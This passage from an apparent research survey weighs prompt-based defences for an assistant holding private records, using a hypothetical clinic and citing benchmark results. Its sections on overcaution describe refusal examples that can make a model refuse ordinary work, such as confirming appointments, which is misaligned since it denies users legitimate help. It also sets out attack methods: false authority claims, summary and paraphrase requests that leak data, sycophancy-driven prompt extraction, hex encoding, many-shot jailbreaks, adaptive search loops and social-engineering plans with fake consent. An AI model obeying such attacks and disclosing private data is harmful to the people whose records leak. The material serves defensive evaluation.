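| Documents | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5, change in fields protected | Claude Sonnet 4.5, change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35 | −5.7 points | +11.4 points |
| Image | 100 | −36.0 points | +42.0 points |
| Text and image | 115 | −24.3 points | +25.2 points |

On text documents, the whole privacy difference comes from two cases. On images, Claude disclosed far more to the supposedly authorised user but also completed far more tasks. The sentence denying access seems to have often made Claude refuse to work with the document at all, which would protect the private field but fail the task.

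That matters because *TRAP* compares the two sentences with each other and does not report how either compares with a request containing neither. The 26.4-point difference could come from the claim of access making Claude less careful, from the denial making it more careful, or from both. An attacker usually adds a false claim to a request that had neither sentence, so only the first effect would help. The attacker's gain could be anywhere from zero to the full 26.4 points, or more if the denial also made Claude less careful in some cases.

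GPT-5 also protected fewer fields for the user with access, but its task accuracy hardly changed, so a general refusal to work is a less likely explanation in its case. The other three proprietary models changed by less than 5 points, and the open models by 2 points or less. The open models again had no privacy instruction for a claim of authority to override.

*TRAP* treats any difference as a weakness because the model cannot verify who is typing. This is correct when a clinic visitor claims to be Keller's doctor. But the test sentences are in the third person and read like something the clinic's own software might add after a login. If the software had checked the user's identity, the model would be right to disclose more to an authorised person. Doing so is dangerous when a visitor can write the same sentence in the same place.

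### Requests that look like ordinary work

An attacker can also ask for a useful piece of work that contains the private data, without arguing about the rules. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared several requests of this kind in *SSP-Bench*, a set of generated tests for safety, security and privacy. They inserted invented names, telephone numbers and other personal details into medical and legal documents, then put the documents into six kinds of request. They ran the resulting 5,000 prompts on 24 models and counted a reply as a leak if it contained any targeted detail word for word.

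| Model | Paraphrase | Summarise | Extract from context | Query as a database | Infer indirectly | Redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 90.0% | 7.6% | 66.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 20.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 94.0% | 1.1% | 62.2% | 0.4% |
| Phi-4 | 99.6% | 85.2% | 76.5% | 0.1% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 98.0% | 1.8% | 96.5% | 57.4% |
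| Average of 24 models | 93.9% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 14.9% | 71.8% | 40.6% |

When asked to rewrite a patient's record in their own words, models leaked personal details in 93.9% of cases on average. Deniz and colleagues argue that such requests succeed because nothing in them signals harmful intent. They also suggest that the structured form of the database requests prompts models to check their policies. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't vary these features separately.

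A redaction request asks the model to remove personal details, so following the request protects the data. GPT-5's leak rate of 0.2% on these requests shows that it can identify the details and leave them out, so its 93.4% leak rate on paraphrases probably has little to do with failing to notice personal information. GPT-5 seems to treat the details as content it has to keep, which is what a person asking for a faithful paraphrase would normally want.

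Some of the other redaction figures also count details that appear in a model's visible reasoning. The Qwen3.5 models leaked in almost every redaction case, largely for this reason. In one example, the reasoning listed the names, but the final answer replaced them all with placeholders. This is a real leak only if the application shows the reasoning to the user.

The scoring can overcount or undercount leaks. It counts a single surviving name as a leak, so paraphrases of whole records can easily produce a high leak rate. It also misses a telephone number if dashes are added. When a language model judged the replies instead, the share of Claude-4.5's replies rated safe fell from 53.9% to 44.4%. For most of the other models, the two methods differed by a few percentage points.

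A person who pasted a record into the prompt would learn nothing new from a paraphrase of it. The clinic's case is more serious because its software adds the record, which the visitor has not seen. A request for a short letter about Keller's next visit could lead the assistant to disclose her diagnosis, even though the request never mentions the diagnosis, her privacy or the assistant's rules. Deniz and colleagues varied the requests but not the privacy instruction, so their leak rates cannot show how many of these disclosures a well-written instruction would prevent.

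### Repeated requests and unusual formats

Attackers can also repeat a request after the model replies. In 2024, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues tested a two-turn attack on ten models. The attacker asked for the contents of the prompt, then challenged the model's reply and asked again. This relied on sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way to a user who disagrees with them. The average attack success rate rose from 17.7% in the first turn to 86.2% in the second. The figures are too old to apply to current models, and part of the increase could come from having a second attempt. They still show that a test with one message can badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

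*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) compared a wider range of attack styles on real custom GPTs, which are assistants that people build on ChatGPT by writing instructions and adding tools or files. The researchers tried to extract the instructions of the most popular ones, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5 models. A plain request to repeat the text worked on 77 of 96 (80.2%).

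They then added an attack style to the same request and tried it on the 19 GPTs that had resisted. These are the results for some of the styles:

| Style | ASR on the 19 resistant GPTs |
|---|---|
| Instruction override | 0% |
| Persona that claims to have no restrictions | 0% |
| Role-play within a rewritten scenario | 21.1% |
| Prescribed structure for the answer | 26.3% |
| Request encoded in hexadecimal | 63.2% |
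| Long series of examples in which an assistant complies | 84.2% |

Both role-play and override did poorly here, in line with *TRAP*. Wu and colleagues think OpenAI had probably trained its models on the older, well-known jailbreaks. That would fit the role-play results, since the familiar persona never worked but the rewritten scenario worked on four GPTs.

The table covers only the 19 GPTs that did not give up their instructions to a plain request, so it doesn't show how the styles would compare on all 96. The sample is also small. The 84.2% is 16 of the 19 GPTs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 94%. The attacks targeted the developer's instructions, which a model may protect less carefully than a medical record.

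Which style works best also depends on what the attacker wants. In another part of the study, Wu and colleagues tried to make GPTs misuse their tools. Among GPTs that had resisted a basic attack, role-play got 64% to run code that listed system files, but only 11.8% to find adult content on the web. Text that made the task look already complete worked on 16% for listing files and 91.2% for finding adult content.

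Most of the apparent advantage of indirect injection in the same tests comes from comparing different groups of GPTs. Placing the instructions in another application that the GPT could read had an ASR of 92.2%, compared with 75.8% for hexadecimal encoding, the best direct style. But the researchers tried indirect injection on all the GPTs, and the direct styles only on those that had already resisted the basic attack. An attacker who used the basic attack first and hexadecimal encoding after a refusal would have succeeded in 131 of 153 cases, or 85.6%.

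### Why the strongest style sets the ceiling

The most protection a prompt can give depends on the strongest attack style, because an attacker can find that style by trying several. Averaging results like these would make sense only if attackers picked a style at random.

Suppose researchers test the clinic's assistant on 100 patient records with four styles. The developer then adds a filter that recognises override prefixes and role-play and blocks them completely. These invented figures show the share of records that each style obtains:

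| Style | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the diagnosis | 20% | 20% |
| Instruction-override prefix | 15% | 0% |
| Role-play framing | 30% | 0% |
| Request for a letter summarising the record | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 28% |
| Strongest style | 90% | 90% |

The filter stops every override and every role-play, and the average improves by 11 percentage points. But an attacker who uses the strongest style, asking for a letter, still gets 90% of the records, the same as before.

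Even 90% may be too low. If the other styles obtain some of the records that the letter misses, an attacker who tries all four will get more. Without the filter, the total could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. If the styles succeeded independently of one another, it would be

$$1 - (0.80 \times 0.85 \times 0.70 \times 0.10) \approx 95\%$$

In practice, the same records would probably resist several styles, so the total would be somewhat lower than that.

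Deniz and colleagues found that Claude-4.5 leaked personal details in 46% of cases when averaged over the six kinds of request, the lowest rate of the 24 models. Its rate was 90% for extraction from context, the kind of request it handled worst. Every model leaked in at least 89% of cases under at least one kind of request, but the worst kind varied between models. For GPT-5 it was paraphrasing, so a defence built around the paraphrase results would have missed Claude-4.5's largest weakness.

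Blocking recognisable attack wording does not lower the highest success rate among attack styles if the most successful style doesn't use such wording. A filter relies on features that distinguish attacks from ordinary requests, and a model trained to resist familiar jailbreaks presumably does something similar. A request for a summary has none of those features, because honest users often ask for summaries. Blocking all summaries would stop the attack but make the assistant less useful.

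Blocking helps when the strongest attack style is easy to recognise. Long series of sample conversations and text in hexadecimal are rare in ordinary use, so an application could reject them without affecting many users. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, an attacker who tried the plain request and then the long series of sample conversations would have obtained the instructions of 93 of the 96 GPTs. With both formats blocked, the plain request and the best remaining style in the table would together have obtained the instructions of 82. The plain request alone would have obtained 77 of those, and a filter for unusual formats would not catch it.

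A developer can try to lower the maximum by writing a privacy instruction about the data instead of the attack. The clinic's instruction could forbid revealing the diagnosis in any reply, including letters, summaries and fiction. GPT-5's redaction results suggest that a capable model can follow such a rule when it is the whole task, but it is less certain that the model would still do so when a visitor asks for a complete and accurate summary. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the paraphrase and summary tests with several privacy instructions that differ in substance. The 93.9% average for paraphrases shows a serious weakness, but without those tests it doesn't establish a plateau.

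## Tests of few-shot refusal examples

Few-shot refusal examples demonstrate what the assistant must withhold, rather than describing it as a privacy instruction does. They work through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt shows a request for a telephone number followed by a polite refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. The amount of protection therefore depends on which requests the model treats as similar.

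### What a model can learn from two refusals

Suppose that in both of the clinic's refusal examples, a visitor asks for a patient's telephone number and the assistant declines. A new visitor then asks for a summary of Keller's record. The assistant might extend the pattern to every request about a patient and refuse. It might write the summary but leave out the private details. Or it might include everything, because the visitor didn't ask for a telephone number.

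One account of in-context learning treats it as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the examples make some rules more probable than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, apply this account to safety examples. If $\theta$ is a rule that the model might follow, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the request and reply in example $i$, then

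$$P(\theta \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

The calculation below for the clinic uses invented figures. Each telephone refusal has a probability of 90% under either privacy rule and 5% under the rule of answering everything. The last column adds a third example, in which the assistant summarises another patient's record without the private details. That reply has a probability of 90% under the broad privacy rule, 10% under the narrow one and 5% under the rule of answering everything.

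| Rule | Before any examples | After two telephone refusals | After the summary example as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every request | 80% | 1% | under 1% |
| Refuse questions that ask for a telephone number | 15% | 74% | 25% |
| Leave private details out of every reply | 5% | 25% | 75% |

The two refusals almost eliminate the rule of answering everything. But the narrow privacy rule remains three times as probable as the broad one, because both predict the refusals equally well. A hundred more telephone refusals would not change that ratio, but a single example of a different kind reverses it. Unlike a refusal, the summary example also shows the assistant how to help with a request while leaving something out.

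Wang, Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the format of examples matters more than the correctness of their answers for some tasks. A real model could therefore learn the form of a polite refusal without learning the rule behind it.

### The DecodingTrust privacy test

The most direct test of refusal examples for private data comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a benchmark that its creators first ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It uses names from the emails of Enron, a collapsed US energy company. The prompt gives a private item for each of five people, such as an email address or a credit card number, and then asks for one person's item. There are three conditions:

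- In the zero-shot condition, the model gets the question without any examples.
- In the three-shot "protect" condition, three similar questions come first, each followed by a refusal.
- In the three-shot "attack" condition, three similar questions come first, each followed by the private item.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, ran this test on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some of the reasoning models had learned to do this from a set of written-out solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Others had learned it from the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). These are the average leak rates, as the share of final answers that disclose the private item:

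| Models | No examples | Three refusals | Three disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 86.3% | 22.4% | 96.5% |
| Reasoning, supervised fine-tuning | 96.7% | 82.7% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning, distillation | 81.5% | 5.1% | 49.7% |

Three refusal examples in the prompt lowered the leak rate of the instruction-tuned models by almost three-quarters. The prompt contained no privacy instruction, only a line describing the model as a helpful assistant, so the reduction came from the examples alone. This is good evidence that refusal examples can protect private data against a direct request.

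This test is also close to the easiest case for refusal examples. The final question asks for the same kind of thing as the questions in the examples, so the model hardly has to generalise. The instruction-tuned models still disclosed the item more than a fifth of the time. The clinic visitor's request for a summary is much less like the examples.

The benefit varied widely with how the model was trained. Without refusal examples, all three groups leaked in more than 80% of cases. Adding them lowered the rate by 76 percentage points in the distilled models but only 14 in the fine-tuned ones. Developers therefore can't use a model's leak rate without the examples to predict how much they will help. Switching to a reasoning model built on the same base could remove most of the protection, even if the prompt stays the same.

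The marginal privacy gains that Kini and colleagues report for the fine-tuned models appeared only in the condition with disclosing examples. Without examples, the fine-tuned models leaked more than the instruction-tuned models, and with refusal examples they leaked almost four times as much.

Kini and colleagues link the problems they find in reasoning models to drift, meaning that the extra training moves a model's outputs away from those of the instruction-tuned original. They measured drift with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. For questions about recent news, the divergence was 294 for a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 for a distilled one. On prompts that invite toxic text, the figures were much closer, at 465 to 474 for fine-tuned models and 330 to 357 for distilled ones. Drift could explain why one group ignored the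 refusals and the other followed them, but the gap between the groups varies with the type of prompt, and Kini and colleagues did not measure drift on the privacy prompts.

Kini and colleagues compare both kinds of reasoning model with the same instruction-tuned average, but the distilled group includes a Llama model and the fine-tuned group contains only Qwen models. This mismatch could explain some of the difference between the groups.

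Examples that disclosed private data lowered the distilled models' leak rate from 81.5% to 49.7%, though they raised it for the instruction-tuned models. If the distilled models had simply continued the pattern, their leak rate should have risen too. Perhaps a series of disclosed addresses and card numbers made the privacy problem more obvious while the model was reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

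As in the sticky-note test, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the distilled models' 5.1% could reflect either a well-learned privacy rule or a tendency to refuse whatever comes after three refusals. If it reflects the second, visitors to the clinic could no longer confirm their appointments.

### Leaks and refusals measured separately

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) tested LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023, under the same three conditions. Its main privacy results are for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It also tested compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, in which two smaller matrices replace each large matrix of weights. The percentages in the names below show how much of the original matrices the compression keeps, measured by their singular values.

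| Model | Leaked, no examples | Refused, no examples | Leaked, three refusals | Refused, three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 30.2% |
| Base 13B | 5.7% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 49.3% |
| 13B compressed with FWSVD, 70% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 48.3% |
| 13B compressed with BASEL, 50% | 42.4% | 0.3% | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| 13B compressed with SVD, 50% | 56.6% | 0.1% | 29.2% | 40.8% |

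The base models' leak rates are very low because the models usually failed to answer the questions. Without examples, the 13B model neither leaked nor refused in about 92% of cases, so it must have written something else, such as a wrong answer or unrelated text. The 7B model did this almost every time. A developer who looked only at the leak rate could wrongly conclude that these models protect the data.

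The refusal rate can be just as misleading. Three examples raised the 13B model's refusals by 47 percentage points but lowered its leaks by only 2.4. Most of the new refusals replaced answers that would not have disclosed anything. The BASEL model's refusals rose by only 2 points, but its leaks fell by 15. So researchers need to report both rates and, ideally, what the remaining answers contained.

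Refusal examples lowered the leak rates of the six compressed models by roughly a third to a half, but they still leaked in 13% to 29% of cases. Asante and colleagues argue that compression removes part of the model's internal signal for refusing. That could explain why the compressed models leaked more than the original, although the original also had much less to leak because it seldom gave the right answer.

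Asante and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2's chat models, which are closer to what a clinic would use. The chat models leaked less than the base models after examples of refusal and more after examples of disclosure. Asante and colleagues attribute both results to the chat models' tendency to follow instructions, which helps whoever supplied the examples.

The exact figures for the condition with disclosing examples need checking. For the original 13B model and both FWSVD versions, the refusal rate in that condition is exactly two-thirds of the rate after refusal examples. Two models compressed by different methods also have identical leak and refusal rates. An averaging or copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

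### Refusal examples against jailbreaks

None of the questions in the *DecodingTrust* privacy test uses role-play or tries to override earlier text. Research on refusal examples under those attacks has mostly measured whether models produce harmful content. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), Wei and colleagues found that a few examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests made models more likely to comply, while a few examples of refusals made jailbreaks less likely to succeed. They argued for using refusal examples this way and called the method in-context defence.

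In February 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on the system prompt that comes with the examples. They used two prompts:

- A role-oriented prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests.
- A task-oriented prompt says that the model's task is to give helpful, accurate and safe answers, and that it must refuse requests that could cause harm.

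The tests combined each prompt with either three refusals of harmful requests or three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. The attacks used six fixed jailbreak templates. Three gave the model a persona, one required it to start with an agreeable phrase, one forbade the usual wording of refusals, and one asked for a poem. Applying the templates to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench produced 3,120 attack prompts. A separate safety model judged the replies.

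The full comparison covers five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the shares of replies that the judge rated safe:

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
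| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples improve role-oriented prompts by up to 4.5 percentage points and weaken task-oriented prompts by up to 21.2. Both figures come from Qwen-7B-Chat. The 4.5-point gain came from adding refusals to the role prompt, while the 21.2-point loss came from adding the harmless exchanges to the task prompt, which lowered its safe rate from 96.5% to 75.3%. Adding refusals to the task prompt lowered its safe rate by 13.6 points.

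The evidence that refusal examples help role prompts is weak. Adding them helped three of the five models, slightly hurt Qwen3-8B, and lowered the safe rate of Qwen3-8B's thinking mode by 13.2 points. The paper reports an average gain of 2.2 points, but this excludes the thinking mode, which the averages for task prompts include. With all five models included, the safe rate falls by 0.9 points on average. The paper's average over all four of its datasets is also a loss of 0.9 points.

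The evidence that examples make task prompts less safe is stronger. Refusals lowered the safe rate by an average of 8.7 points on AdvBench. But they made almost no difference to Llama-2 with the task prompt. The harmless exchanges raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate by 4.7 points on AdvBench, and adding examples raised it by 8.4 points on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

In this study, a written instruction usually helped more than the refusal examples. The role prompt alone raised the safe rate of every model by at least 9 points, and by almost 39 points in the thinking mode. This left much less room for the examples to help, since four of the models already had safe rates above 94%. The study did not test the examples without one of the system prompts, so it cannot show what they do alone.

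Wang, Yang and colleagues propose two mechanisms. With a role prompt, refusals are further evidence that the model is a safe assistant, as in the Bayesian account. With a task prompt, the examples compete with the instruction for attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the instruction has $L_0$ tokens and the examples have $L_F$, they argue that the share of attention on the instruction falls roughly in line with

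$$\frac{L_0}{L_0 + L_F}$$

With a 40-token instruction and 160 tokens of examples, that share would be a fifth. But the same calculation applies to the role prompt, which is about as long and is followed by the same examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that the role prompt keeps its influence because it comes first, while the examples push the task prompt towards the middle. Yet their definition of the defence puts the system prompt before the examples in both cases. They did not measure attention in the models, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses.

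The study also used only one wording of each prompt, and the two differ in more than whether they describe a role or a task. Both tell the model to refuse harmful requests. A different task prompt might have worked better with examples. The results show that adding refusal examples can weaken a prompt that already works, so developers should test the combination on the model they use.

The comparison of defences also gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether refusal examples helped against the strongest attack or only against weaker ones. The difference between attacks can be large. Without a defence, Pangu's average safe rate over the six templates was 84.3%, but it was 98.5% for the request for a poem and 63.1% for the template that made the model start with an agreeable phrase.

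How far these results apply to private data is uncertain. Models are usually trained to refuse requests for help with hacking, so a refusal example can reinforce something they already do. But most models answer ordinary questions about a document in their prompt, so refusal examples for Keller's record would have to establish a new rule. A persona or an override prefix might displace that rule more easily than one the model also learned in training.

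None of these studies tests whether refusals of requests for private data hold up under role-play or override attacks on current models. The *DecodingTrust* conditions include private data but not these attacks, which the February 2026 study tests without private data. A test to fill this gap would need records in the prompt, several sets of refusal examples, and requests for the same private item made directly, through role-play, with an override prefix, and as part of a summary. It would also need harmless requests to measure how often the examples make the assistant refuse ordinary work.

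### Examples of attacks the developer already knows

A developer could try to counter role-play by adding an example of a refused role-play to the prompt, and do the same for each other attack. Hines and colleagues warned in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that such examples cover only the attacks a developer already knows about. An attacker can look for a kind of request that the examples don't resemble. The paper proposes marking outside text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions.

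Hines and colleagues also warned that such examples can leak test labels. If the test uses attacks similar to those in the prompt, the model has already seen some of the correct responses. The score then measures how well the model recognises attacks like the examples, and the defence may do much worse against new kinds of attack.

The same concern applies to the *DecodingTrust* results, because the three refusals and the final question follow one pattern. The results fairly measure protection against repeated direct requests. To measure protection against other types of request, researchers would have to leave those types out of the examples and test only those types. For instance, the clinic's developer could write refusals of direct questions and role-play, then test only requests for letters and summaries.

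### When the attacker supplies the examples

An attacker can use in-context learning too. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues wrote prompts containing invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added the request they wanted answered. This usually failed with a handful of conversations but often worked with hundreds.

The effect followed a power law. If $n$ is the number of examples, the probability of a harmful reply is approximately given by

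$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is large when the reply is unlikely and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. $C$ sets how resistant the model is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly examples wear that resistance down, and $K$ is the level that remains after very many examples. With invented values of $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the probability rises like this:

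| Examples | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 60.7% |

This model would look fairly safe in a test with four examples, although the model itself is the same at four examples as at 256. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that further safety training mainly raised the starting resistance and did little to change how quickly added examples reduced it. If training doubled $C$ in the invented case, the attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability.

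The developer could respond by adding more refusal examples, but would have to pay for the extra text in every conversation and cover every kind of request that might disclose something. The attacker needs examples for only one kind of request, in a single conversation, and can put them after the developer's. When Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested defences against many-shot jailbreaking, refusal examples helped only slightly, while written warnings around the user's message helped much more.

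Later attacks needed fewer examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 method that succeeded against defended models by adding the special tokens that mark roles in a conversation. Blocking those tokens would not stop a series of examples written in ordinary text. Such a series worked in 2025 on most of the custom GPTs that had resisted a plain request.

A length limit meant to block such a series would have to cover all of a visitor's messages in a conversation, because the visitor could spread the examples over several messages.

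## Tests with attackers that adapt to the defence

Most of the tests described so far used fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker learns from each reply, and *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that such an attacker can learn from refusals and failed attempts too. For example, a refusal from the clinic's assistant shows a visitor which wording to avoid.

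### How the search works

People and programs that attack adaptively repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more requests.
2. Send them and observe the replies.
3. Score how close each reply came to the goal.
4. Revise the most promising requests and start again.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar cycle, which the company automates to test its own assistants. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built a program that works this way. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a selection of earlier attacks and their results, then writes eight new ones. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps good attacks of several kinds so that it doesn't search only variations of one idea. It sends up to 800 queries per case.

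The search depends heavily on the score, because if the attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, all failures would look the same and the search would be little better than guessing. If one refusal from the clinic's assistant reveals that Keller has a long-term condition and another reveals nothing, neither gives the diagnosis, but a ten-point scale can rank the first above the second. The attacker can then build on the prompt that produced it.

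Attempts are harder to score when the goal is to learn a secret. An attacker who wants an assistant to send an email can check whether it arrived, but a visitor who doesn't know Keller's diagnosis can't be sure an answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes two ways around this for secret system prompts. The attacker can practise on applications whose prompts are already public, or ask another language model whether a reply looks like a leak. A patient of the clinic could more easily practise on their own record.

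### Prompts that mark or repeat text

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including two that change the prompt to try to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. The researchers tested both on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools for office and travel tasks and one tool result contains the attacker's instruction.

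With AgentDojo's fixed attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was as low as 1%. With the adaptive search, Nasr and colleagues report an ASR above 95% for both defences. These are the results by model, as the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded:

| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, adaptive | Spotlighting, fixed | Spotlighting, adaptive | Sandwiching, fixed | Sandwiching, adaptive |
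|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 0% | 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. Its ASR was only 5% without any defensive prompt, so most of its resistance came from the training. On Gemini and the ordinary Llama, the two prompts stopped few of even the fixed attacks. The jump from 1% to 99% therefore shows how misleading a fixed test can be, but it doesn't show that adaptive attacks defeated a strong prompt, because the prompts added little protection even against fixed attacks.

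Spotlighting lowered GPT-5 Mini's adaptive ASR from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 of the 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompts made the models no more robust therefore fits only the other three models. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible because they ran one search per case and results vary widely between runs. However, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker would probably gain more from starting a new search than from continuing the same one.

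Neither prompt is a privacy instruction, and the attacks were meant to trigger tool calls, so the results matter to the clinic mainly as a warning about its testing. A developer who tried a list of known attacks on GPT-5 Mini would have seen no failures with or without the extra text, and could not have told which prompt was better.

### What human attackers add

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching, so both defences can fail. But the counts depend on how many attacks people submitted, so they don't measure how much either defence helped.

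The contest also measured ASR per submission on the same task with and without each defence. With Spotlighting, which marks outside text, ASR rose on four of six models, including from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Sandwiching also had mixed results. Spotlighting probably did not make Gemini so much easier to attack. Participants may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, and the people who attempted each version may have differed in skill. Each comparison also used only one task, so the rates are too noisy to show whether the prompts helped.

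On the 29 cases that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. A prompt that withstands an automated search may therefore still fail against a person. This comparison favours the people, because there were hundreds of them and only one search. But one participant who attempted all 29 cases succeeded in 75%, so skilled individuals can match the program.

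In a larger contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. For breaches of confidentiality, the category closest to the clinic's problem, the average ASR was 7.8% for direct prompt injection and 29.8% for indirect. Both averages are well above the 3.4% implied by the totals, so the paper must weight or count attempts differently when calculating them. They are still evidence that private data was easier to get through documents and tool results than through typed messages.

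The organisers then replayed a selection of attacks from the contest. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours with one query, and most models approached 100% with ten. So a model could refuse most individual attacks and still fail on almost every target.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder contest, in which attackers usually also had to make the assistant hide the attack from its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. At 0.5%, they needed about 200 attempts for each success, which would discourage a curious visitor to the clinic's website but not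 someone using a program to automate the attempts.

The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since they saw the conversation before they wrote the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message to cause it. The contest has had further rounds, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### A privacy instruction against a strategic attacker

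Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, tested a privacy instruction against an attacker that had learned from earlier failures. Their March 2026 simulation has three assistants that exchange messages for different people. The first sends someone's personal information to the second, and the third tries to get it from the second. In one example, Emily gives her assistant David the time of a meeting and her ID number. Her subordinate Mike asks for both, although he is entitled only to the time.

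The main comparison used 15 of these situations, with five runs of each, and gpt-4.1-mini played all three assistants. Each situation had one to three private items and one to three items that the second assistant was allowed to share. Privacy preservation is the fraction of private items that the assistant kept private, and helpfulness is the fraction of permitted items that it passed on.

Ordinary attackers had only a general instruction to obtain both kinds of information. To create strategic attackers, Wen and colleagues had GPT-5 write attack plans, try them in simulation, study the conversations that leaked the most, and write better plans. The process ran for ten rounds and used about 400 simulated conversations for each situation.

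| Second assistant's prompt | Privacy, ordinary attacker | Helpfulness, ordinary attacker | Privacy, strategic attacker | Helpfulness, strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy instruction | 35.5% | 81.2% | 8.8% | 94.9% |
| Privacy instruction | 48.1% | 73.1% | 11.8% | 94.1% |

Against ordinary attackers, the instruction protected another 12.6% of the private items, although the assistant also withheld more of what it was allowed to share. Against strategic attackers, it protected only another 3.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with 15 situations. The assistant disclosed about nine in ten private items to strategic attackers with or without the instruction, the clearest measured case of a privacy prompt adding little protection.

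The strategic attackers followed plans that GPT-5 had developed against a different defence, in which another model advises the assistant during the conversation. Wen and colleagues reused these plans without adapting them to this instruction. An attacker who worked directly against the instruction might have obtained some of the remaining 11.8%.

Most of the successful plans would look like ordinary messages between colleagues. In some, the attacker invented a deadline, an official request or the owner's consent. In others, the attacker stated a value and asked the assistant to confirm or correct it, asked for only part of a private item, or demanded a yes-or-no answer. None of these plans requires the assistant to abandon its rules, so a filter for override prefixes would catch very few of them.

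The assistant seems to have disclosed these items even though it could tell they were private. When Wen and colleagues described the people involved and asked directly which items could be shared, gpt-4.1-mini labelled 97% of the private ones correctly. In conversation, it protected fewer than half of them, even with the instruction. Some of these leaks may be priority failures, but if the assistant believes a false claim of consent, the item no longer seems private and disclosing it appears to follow the rule.

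### What a better prompt changed

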